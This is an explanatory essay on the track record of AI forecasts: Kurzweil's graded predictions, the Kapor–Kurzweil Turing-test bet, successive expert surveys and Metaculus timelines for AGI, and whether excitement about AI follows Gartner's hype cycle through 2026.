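Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009, and marked this correct. He reasonably counted music players and phones as personal computers. But his examples of embedding included devices in shirt pockets or hanging from belt loops, and a travel jacket with 18 pockets. A phone in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing. If it were, the prediction would already have been true when he made it, because people carried electronic organisers in their pockets in the 1990s.

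Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers "on and around their bodies". To defend a grade of "essentially correct", he counted the devices around an imagined person at a desk, including the printer, and got close to a dozen. He added that chips with several processing cores would soon push the number higher, which treats each core as a separate computer.

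For chips built in layers, the word in dispute was "commonly". In January 2010 he claimed that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that such chips were a niche product, and cited a market survey that expected them to have about 6% of the market outside memory by 2015. In his full analysis Kurzweil narrowed the claim to most chips of two kinds, image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, and kept the verdict that the prediction was not false. (Layered memory has since become standard in flash drives and AI processors, so he was right about the direction.)

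Rennie's larger complaint was that Kurzweil's best predictions were unoriginal and that most of the others had loopholes. Kurzweil gets credit for foreseeing in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach networks of information, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that by 2010 computers would "disappear" because they would be small enough to vanish into clothing and surroundings. Rennie pointed out that if smartphones satisfy that prediction, it was already true when Kurzweil made it, because some of the audience probably had one.

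Kurzweil argued that critics had picked out his failures and read his words too narrowly. This was a fair complaint about Anissimov's seven examples, but Armstrong's volunteers worked from the full list and still gave low marks. Kurzweil also sometimes preferred a narrow reading himself. When a critic objected that hardly anyone wore glasses that project images onto the eye, he replied that he had never said such displays would be common.

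### How late is too late?

Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. He later called this "off by a few years", since IBM was building such a machine, Sequoia, for 2012. A critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil said Sequoia would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer then running. If speed doubles every year, an eightfold gap takes three years to close, so Kurzweil was measuring in years the same miss that the critic was measuring in speed.

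Kurzweil argues that small delays shouldn't count because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. In his film about the singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future was correct. This is a good argument for a thirty-year forecast that most people thought absurd, but a much weaker one for the 2009 list. Few people in 1999 doubted that portable computers would get lighter or that phones would someday translate speech, so the date was the only risky part of those predictions.

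Some readers believe that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If they are right, his predictions may be running ten years late, which would move human-level AI from 2029 to 2039, or everything may take twice as long as he expects, which would move it to 2059. Armstrong proposed regrading the 2019 list in 2029 and 2039 to find out which is closer. The score will probably rise in either case, because most of the predictions concern things that stay true once they have happened.

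### Predictions with several parts

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2009 "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain conventional. One of the volunteers marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though the only part that predicted a change was wrong.

Grading such passages as a whole can be just as unfair in the other direction. If a passage has four independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten random passages himself and found five at least partly true. Another reader, who required every part to be right, rated the same ten passages 10% to 20% accurate.

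This can't explain the volunteers' low marks, though, because they graded 172 separate statements, more than Kurzweil had counted. Splitting the predictions could still have lowered his score, because one mistaken assumption could make several statements wrong. It could also have raised his score, because a forecaster who is right that chips will get cheaper can collect marks for laptops, phones and music players. The 172 statements therefore amount to far fewer independent tests, and a difference of a few percentage points between gradings means little.

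### The AI forecasts that look better now

Around 2020, a reader who had graded some of the earlier predictions commented on Armstrong's results that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had been much more accurate about software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good only in the previous few years, and the reader doubted that anyone could have predicted them from the methods available in 1999.

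Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009, and defended this by citing apps that reached the market late that year. Samsung and Apple now build live call translation into their phones, so the technology became common about fifteen years late, though most people seldom use it. He also expected that by 2019 most computing power would go to neural networks and "genetic algorithms", programs that imitate natural selection. Genetic algorithms remain a minor technique, but companies now build their largest data centres mainly for neural networks. His prediction that dictation would replace most typing is still false, and ordinary computers do not use the carbon nanotube chips he expected by 2019.

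Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has gained the most credibility. In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's timetable in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, and predicted that the singularity would be "a very long time coming". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain in detail, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely by 2045, mainly because of a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. If each step takes enough extra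 work, faster tools only keep progress from slowing.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book and had cited only a 2001 essay. He also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. For software, he cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this speedup, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

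The planning example shows that software can improve faster than hardware on at least one well-defined problem. The genome argument is weaker, because a short set of instructions can still be very hard to work out. Allen and Greaves seem to have been right that understanding the brain would be slow, but wrong that this would hold AI back so much, since language models did not depend on that understanding. Kurzweil had also expected researchers to reach human-level AI by reverse-engineering the brain, so even if it arrives by 2029 as he predicted, he will have been partly wrong about the method.

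### The bet with Mitch Kapor

A bet gives Kurzweil's 2029 forecast better resolution criteria than most. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

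*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets demanding rules for the bet. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The computer may invent a life story. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral third member, or their stand-ins, chooses the judges and settles the details.

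A session must include at least three trials, but Kapor and Kurzweil did not specify how many the computer has to pass, and that number could decide the bet. If a computer had a 60% chance of passing each trial, independently of the others, it would have a 94% chance of passing at least one of three but only a 22% chance of passing all three.

The bet still appears to be open in 2026, with no winner announced. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil rejected the claim and, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), expected many more dubious ones. Much stronger evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the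 time. But the bet gives judges two hours, in which they can test memory, consistency and odd gaps in knowledge.

In September 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus thought Kurzweil would probably win his bet. 524 of them gave him an 85% chance on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which uses the terms of the bet. A smaller group of 174 gave a median estimate of April 2029 for when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, eight months before his deadline.

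## Do experts always say it is twenty years away?

People have joked for decades that human-level AI is always twenty years away, and public predictions do cluster at roughly that distance. But AI researchers' forecasts have moved much closer over four surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, asked them nearly the same question. In 2016 the researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task within 45 years. By the end of 2024 they gave the same chance within 18 years. On Metaculus, the date for a weaker kind of AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026.

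### Ninety-five predictions

Much of the evidence for the joke comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two researchers at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If they predicted only superintelligence, or something a little short of human-level AI, he used the date unchanged.

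Turning some phrases into dates required judgment. "Within a hundred years" could be a deadline or a range that starts today. Using the midpoint of that range might date the prediction fifty years earlier than "in about a hundred years", even if both speakers meant the same thing.

Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The cluster is modest, since about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it, and experts often differed from one another by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala called it weak evidence that experts prefer that distance. The cynical explanation is that predicting AI in twenty years makes a researcher's work sound important, and nobody can prove the prediction wrong before the researcher retires.

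They had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists who study expert judgment find that people get good at a task when they repeat it often and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict when AI will arrive get neither the repetition nor the quick feedback.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on an error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they had apparently used a column that recorded how each predictor arrived at a date. It labelled 62 entries "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the date rested on an expert's intuition. Experts who gave an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that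 Grace was right.

Armstrong then counted again, using groups that AI Impacts had drawn up by occupation:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, with only 13 predictions from AGI researchers, so 54% of them is seven. Still, it seems to be mainly futurists and people trying to build AGI who say it is twenty years away. AGI researchers may know more than other AI researchers, or people who already believe AGI is close may be more likely to work on it.

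The collection has a broader selection problem, because it contains only predictions from people who chose to make them in public. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that these predictions put AI roughly a decade earlier than those of similar people who answered surveys. We would expect this gap if surprising dates were more likely to be published. AI Impacts also cut the list from 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results that the collectors had entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years.

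### Just in time to live forever

A popular explanation for optimistic dates is that people expect the technology that could save them from death to arrive just before they would die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, formulated this as the "Maes–Garreau law" in 2007, naming it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive around the time they expect to die. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Twelve of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death, about 17% would have fallen in that window, so there was hardly any clustering.

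A second test of the law is whether older people expect AI sooner. If the law held, a thirty-year-old would tend to put AI about fifty years away and a seventy-year-old about fifteen. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and how many years away they put AI, which is practically zero. The law therefore does not describe this group, though it may describe a few famous people.

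### What the failed predictions can tell us

By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had already passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala found that the number of years between making a prediction and its predicted date was spread in much the same way for these failures as for the whole collection. They suspected that recent predictions suffered from the same errors.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a flaw in this inference. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year and one thirty-year. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Short predictions fail first, so failed predictions should tend to be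 shorter than the full set even if forecasters never change their habits. If the two sets look alike, the later forecasters must have behaved differently from the earlier ones.

Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, which supports the joke that it is always twenty years away. But most of these predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they reveal little about the long run. The six oldest, from before 1980, all put AI less than thirty years away, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time.

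Six outspoken people are a poor guide to the views of a whole field. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people who worked on computing, and their median answer was fifty years. His form apparently had no option between twenty and fifty years, so the true median may have been lower. But more than half of them chose an answer longer than twenty years, while the best-known enthusiasts were promising AI sooner.

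### What AI researchers answer when someone asks them

Surveys of a defined group avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI experts by what date there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was between 2040 and 2050 (Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reposted online in 2025).

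AI Impacts began its own series of surveys in 2016. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to consider when this will be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

| When the researchers answered | Year with a 50% chance | Distance |
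|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 2059 and later corrected it slightly.) The predicted date hardly moved for the first six years, so the predicted wait shortened by about six years. The date then moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those surveys.

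The 2023 survey invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, so a change in who answered could have produced the jump. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and saw no notable effect.

The latest figures appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers gave their answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian financial news site, 1,580 researchers remained in the analysis and the response rate was 10%. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. If those staff expect AI sooner than academics do, a balanced sample would have produced a date earlier than 2042.

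### How the question changes the date

Each respondent to the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, a year that any individual respondent may not have given.

The pairs came from two versions of the question. Half the respondents were asked for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others were asked for the chance that machines would get there within 10, 20 and 40 years. The forecasts reached 50% after 17 years among people who named years, and after 34 among people who named probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows how large the inconsistency is in the raw answers. The median respondent asked to name a year for a 50% chance put it 20 years ahead, but the median respondent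 asked for the chance within 20 years gave 30%.

An even larger gap appeared in the answers about jobs. Another group of respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their 50% date was 2116. This is strange, because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but thinking about real jobs may have made these respondents more cautious. Before the question about all jobs, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last that machines take over.

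Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and jobs, took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and got 2073, though he had very little confidence that the median was the better choice. He also recommended giving a range instead of a single year. His range ran from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. So the same survey can yield 2040, 2047, 2073 or 2116, and newspapers mostly printed 2047.

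The trend holds despite these differences because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly the same from one survey to the next. The forecast date for automating all jobs also moved closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 142 years to 74. Even the 34-year estimate that some respondents gave in 2023 was shorter than the combined estimate from the year before.

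### A panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade predictions of AGI, reports that the panel defines AGI as AI that beats experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050.

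The forecast is more cautious than it looks because the 2050 date is conditional. The experts put the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 at 80%, and 2050 is their median date only if it does. This implies about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median date would be later than 2050.

Strictly, the question was whether most panelists would agree that AGI existed, and they might disagree about a machine that plainly met the definition. An earlier report from the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, had a similar problem. Readers objected that it presented guesses about other panelists' opinions as plain probabilities, and the institute changed the wording.

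The panel's strict definition of AGI explains only part of the difference between its date and the AI Impacts survey's. The panel's AGI must beat top experts, which is harder than beating ordinary workers, but it doesn't have to do physical work and can cost more than a person. The AI Impacts definition is stricter about physical work and cost, yet its date is eight years earlier.

Some researchers say AGI already exists when it is defined more loosely. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but probably few people on the institute's panel think AGI already exists under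 the institute's definition.

### The date that moved away

Metaculus forecasters can change their forecasts at any time, so the site shows shifts of opinion that an annual survey would miss. In one question, they predict when a "weakly general" AI will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the American college entrance exam and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question can stay open even as AI improves, because somebody has to put one system through all four tests.

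In early 2020 the forecasters expected this around 2051. Later they moved it to January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported. That month passed and the question stayed open. The more recent dates, starting with the one in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, went back and forth:

| When the forecast stood | Median date | Distance |
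|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 months |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |

In the eleven months from August 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date moved sixteen months later. Starting the series in August 2025 therefore suggests that AI recedes as we approach it, but starting in February 2025 suggests the opposite, as does starting in 2020, even more strongly, when the date was about thirty years away.

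The shift toward later dates may already be over. Another reading from Metaculus has a median of September 3, 2027. The exact day of this reading is uncertain, but it must be later than the June 20, 2026 reading, because the number of comments on the question had risen from 617 to 682. The median date was therefore less than fifteen months away. The forecast for a stronger "general AI" also moved closer, from July 2032 in the February 2025 reading to November 2030.

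### When postponing is reasonable

Among these series, only public predictions stayed about the same distance away, at least on either side of 2000, and only the Metaculus date moved further away, for about a year. Neither pattern proves that the forecasters were wrong. Suppose you believe that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has not arrived after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so your median date is 20 years away. If a year goes by without AI and you learn nothing else, your median is still 20 years away, so you can give the same answer every year without contradicting yourself.

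On Metaculus, a forecaster with a belief of this kind would have moved the date back by eleven months in eleven months. The date moved back by sixteen, which leaves five months to explain. Some forecasters may have been unsure whether the monthly chance was high or low, and each month that passed without the event was a small reason to think it was low.

Repeated forecasts of "twenty years" become less credible as the wait goes on. If "twenty years" means a 50% chance of arrival within that time, someone who has said it for sixty years would have given so long a wait a chance of ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%. Someone who said "sixty years" at the start would have given it a 50% chance. If we had found both equally credible at first, we should now favour the second by four to one. This counts against the first forecaster's method, but it doesn't refute their current date if they now have better reasons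 for it, such as systems that can already do part of the work.

A forecast that moves closer needs the same scrutiny. The researchers who moved theirs 13 years closer in 2023 had just seen ChatGPT, and they may have been reacting to the excitement as well as the evidence. But they don't seem to have overreacted. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that AI researchers still underestimated progress in their forecasts for 2025 and 2026.

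Forecasters changed their predicted dates again in November 2026, after METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the change but asked why forecasters had needed the report when Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own pace. He thought many forecasters should have made the correction months earlier. He also warned that they were predicting different events, since some meant an AI that fully automates AI research and others meant one that can do every digital task.

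## Does excitement about AI follow a hype cycle?

Investors, journalists and the public, like forecasters, have gone through several rounds of excitement and disappointment about AI since the 1950s. Many people in the technology business believe that these rounds follow a standard pattern called the hype cycle, in which enthusiasm for an invention rises too high, falls too low and then recovers. Most technologies do not follow the whole pattern, and AI has followed it only loosely. Between 2024 and 2026, enthusiasm for AI rose and fell several times while models kept improving and investment stayed high.

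### The five stages

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, drew the first hype cycle in 1995. The curve shows how expectations of a technology change over time. It begins with an "innovation trigger", such as a breakthrough or a product launch, which attracts attention before there is much to buy. Publicity then leads to the "peak of inflated expectations", where a few projects succeed, more fail, and there is, in Gartner's words, "still more hype than proof". In the "trough of disillusionment", early customers complain of poor performance and low returns, and some suppliers go out of business. The surviving suppliers improve their products, and on the "slope of enlightenment" more companies work out what the technology is good for. At the "plateau of productivity", mainstream companies adopt it.

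Every year Gartner publishes charts that place dozens of technologies on this curve. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, the firm judges their positions partly from share prices, media mentions and client questions. Mark Raskino of Gartner told the newspaper that a full cycle can last from 10 to 30 years.

The hype cycle combines two simpler curves: a burst of excitement that soon fades, and an "S-curve" of maturity, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose excitement adds 80, 30, 10 and 0 points to expectations in four successive periods, while maturity adds 5, 15, 40 and 60. The totals are 85, 45, 50 and 60, with a peak, a trough and a recovery. If the technology matures faster and adds 10, 65, 90 and 100 points, the totals are 90, 95, 100 and 100, with no trough. If it never matures and adds 5 points every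 time, they are 85, 35, 15 and 5, with no recovery. People hope to learn from the hype cycle how fast a technology will mature, but they need to know that first to predict which of these paths it will take.

### How many technologies complete the cycle

Researchers who checked Gartner's charts found problems with them. Steinert and Leifer's *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010) examined the charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these (tidal power, solar panels and a way of turning coal into gas before burning it), it compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. It strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended a mathematical model, so that the firm's analysts could work from measurements. Dedehayir and Steinert's *The hype cycle model* (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases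 and found patterns that did not agree with its reports. Dedehayir and Steinert still thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though not necessarily as stages of Gartner's cycle.

For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of Gartner's main chart. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." The first chart, from 1995, showed speech recognition as nearly ready, but the technology took decades longer to mature. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, over 50 of them only once. Mullany found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved through the stages roughly in order.

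The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If both figures describe the same group, only about half of breakthrough technologies enter the trough, since the four in ten that recover make up a fifth of the total. By this estimate, even if AI is in the trough, it is not bound to recover.

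These estimates are rough because they depend on Gartner's placements and on how each reader interprets them. Mullany listed cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that had followed the cycle. But The Economist said cloud computing had succeeded without euphoria or a bust, and that 3D printing in the home had never recovered. If two careful readers of the same charts can't agree on whether such familiar technologies followed the cycle, it will be hard to tell whether AI is following it.

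Even a complete hype cycle would not prove that the technology had matured. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social processes alone can make expectations rise, fall and rise again. People may become excited because others are, tire of the subject and later return to it, regardless of what the technology can do.

### The two AI winters

People who expect AI to fall into a trough are often thinking of the "AI winters", two periods when interest and funding dropped sharply. Before the first, leading researchers had made predictions with deadlines. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and two years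 later Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation".

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, he concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and he blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to consider after five steps, but 100 billion billion after twenty, so a method that works on a toy problem may be useless on a real one. The council cut its support for AI, though groups at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex carried on. In the United States, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, turned to projects with clearer military uses, and in 1976 it let its speech-understanding programme end without a successor.

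Researchers at Stanford University kept working on MYCIN through these years, a program that used several hundred rules to recommend treatments for blood infections. Programs like this, known as expert systems, set off the next boom. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies bought expert systems and Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran many of them.

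The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Many expert systems were expensive to update and failed on cases their rules did not cover. Start-ups closed, and DARPA cut its AI spending again. Neural networks had only a small following, but work on them continued, and in 1989 a group at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes.

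The Economist article cited this history as evidence against the hype cycle, because AI had gone from hype to despair more than once without reaching the final stage. This is true if we treat AI as a single technology. But investors in the 1980s had bet on hand-written rules, and most of the later recovery came from neural networks, which learn from examples. Someone who held shares in a maker of Lisp machines until AI recovered would have lost their whole investment. The winters are evidence that the field can survive the failure of its leading method, but weaker evidence that a disappointing method will eventually succeed.

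### When a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists of technological expectations study how predictions affect the people who hear them. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Researchers say that a technology is possible and will be valuable. Funders and companies accept this, set aside money and hire people. The researchers then have to deliver what they promised, and rival companies feel they must join in or fall behind. Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente brought together work of this kind in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006).

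Moore's law shows how a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore began by observing how many components fitted on a chip. The industry later wrote its expected progress into shared roadmaps, so each supplier knew what its machines would have to do by a given year and assumed the others would be ready too. The curve that Moravec and Kurzweil extended into the future was therefore steady partly because companies worked to meet a schedule.

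Claims that superintelligence is near could work in the same way. They attract money for data centres and talented people to the field, and the better models that result make the claims more believable. But money and talent do not guarantee success. In 1982 the Japanese government launched a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason, and the United States and Britain started their own programmes for fear of falling behind. The Japanese project ended without producing the intelligent machines its planners had described.

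Some critics think talk of superintelligence mainly serves AI companies. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading term that hides ordinary automation and helps concentrate power in a few technology firms. A company that seems to be building the most important machine in history can ask for more money and political attention than one that sells office software. It can also shift attention from the harm its current products do to future machines.

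A company's motives are a good reason to trust its claim less, but they cannot show that the claim is false. Suppose you give a claim a 20% chance of being true before a company makes it, and you think the company would make it with 90% probability if it were true and 60% if it were false. Hearing the claim should then raise your estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. If the company would be equally likely to make the claim either way, your estimate should stay at 20%, and you would have to judge the claim by other evidence, such as tests that outsiders run. Bender and Hanna also argue that the technology itself falls short, and that part of their case depends on what AI systems can do. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, an analysis from a European think tank, accepts some of the sceptics' concerns but suggests that others underestimate what is unusual about current progress.

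Sceptics can have financial interests too. Gartner, for example, sells advice on how to avoid buying new technology too early or too late, so it benefits if clients believe that hype is common and that experts can see through it.

### Thirty years of newspaper articles

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, covers one of the longest periods of any study of the mood around AI. Fast and Horvitz collected the paragraphs about AI from New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016, and paid people online to label each one for optimism, pessimism and particular hopes and fears. Coverage shrank during the second AI winter and grew sharply from 2009. It was more often optimistic than pessimistic throughout, but worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about jobs became more common towards the end.

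The timing of the coverage does not closely match technical progress. Coverage began to surge three years before 2012, when a neural network won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin and convinced many researchers that the method worked. The study covers only one newspaper, whose editors may have followed their own changing interests. But it shows that hope and fear can grow together, which a graph with a single line for "expectations" would hide.

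Newspaper coverage can also differ from what the public feels. In June 2025, before that summer's disappointment, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half said they were more concerned than excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Most of the public therefore had little enthusiasm to lose when investors lost some of theirs that autumn.

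### Disappointment and alarm, 2024 to 2026

Generative AI, which produces text and images, had already been through one round of disappointment in the summer of 2024. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, wrote in Fortune that the technology's fall would be painful but not a bad thing. In August, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI had passed the peak of inflated expectations. The Economist reported that month that shares in Western AI companies had dropped 10% from their July high, and that 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year.

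A year later, on August 5, 2025, Gartner (2025) placed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little or no supervision, at the peak of its chart. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5. Many users found it only a little better than the models it replaced, and some missed the warmer manner of GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI restored within days. Later that month a report from MIT's NANDA project claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The claim rested partly on interviews with 52 organisations, thin support for so high a figure, but it reached investors who were already nervous. In October the Bank of England warned of a possible sharp correction in share prices, and in December MIT Technology Review looked back on "the great AI hype correction of 2025".

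GPT-5 seemed worse than it was because people who remembered GPT-4 as a leap expected another, but much of the improvement had already come in earlier releases. OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, including o3 less than four months before GPT-5. METR tested GPT-5 at the time and found it roughly on the existing trend.

Progress may even have been speeding up as the mood got worse. Between August and November 2025, Metaculus forecasters pushed back their predicted date for "weakly general" AI by seven months. METR found faster growth at Anthropic over the period from October 2025, though an average over that whole period can't show how much of the increase came that autumn.

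By February 2026 investors were worrying that AI would work too well, only a few months after fearing that it would not work well enough. Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a scenario set in 2028 in which AI agents do so much of the work that output keeps growing while consumers lose the income to buy it. The scenario drew millions of views, and news reports linked it to a fall in the shares of major technology and financial companies. Critics attacked its economics, and Citrini called it a thought exercise.

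Forecasters' expectations rose later than the market's in 2026. The Metaculus date kept moving later until at least July, five months after the Citrini scenario, and moved closer only afterwards. There was therefore no single mood for a hype cycle to describe that year, since high expectations returned in the winter judging by share prices but not until the second half of the year judging by Metaculus.

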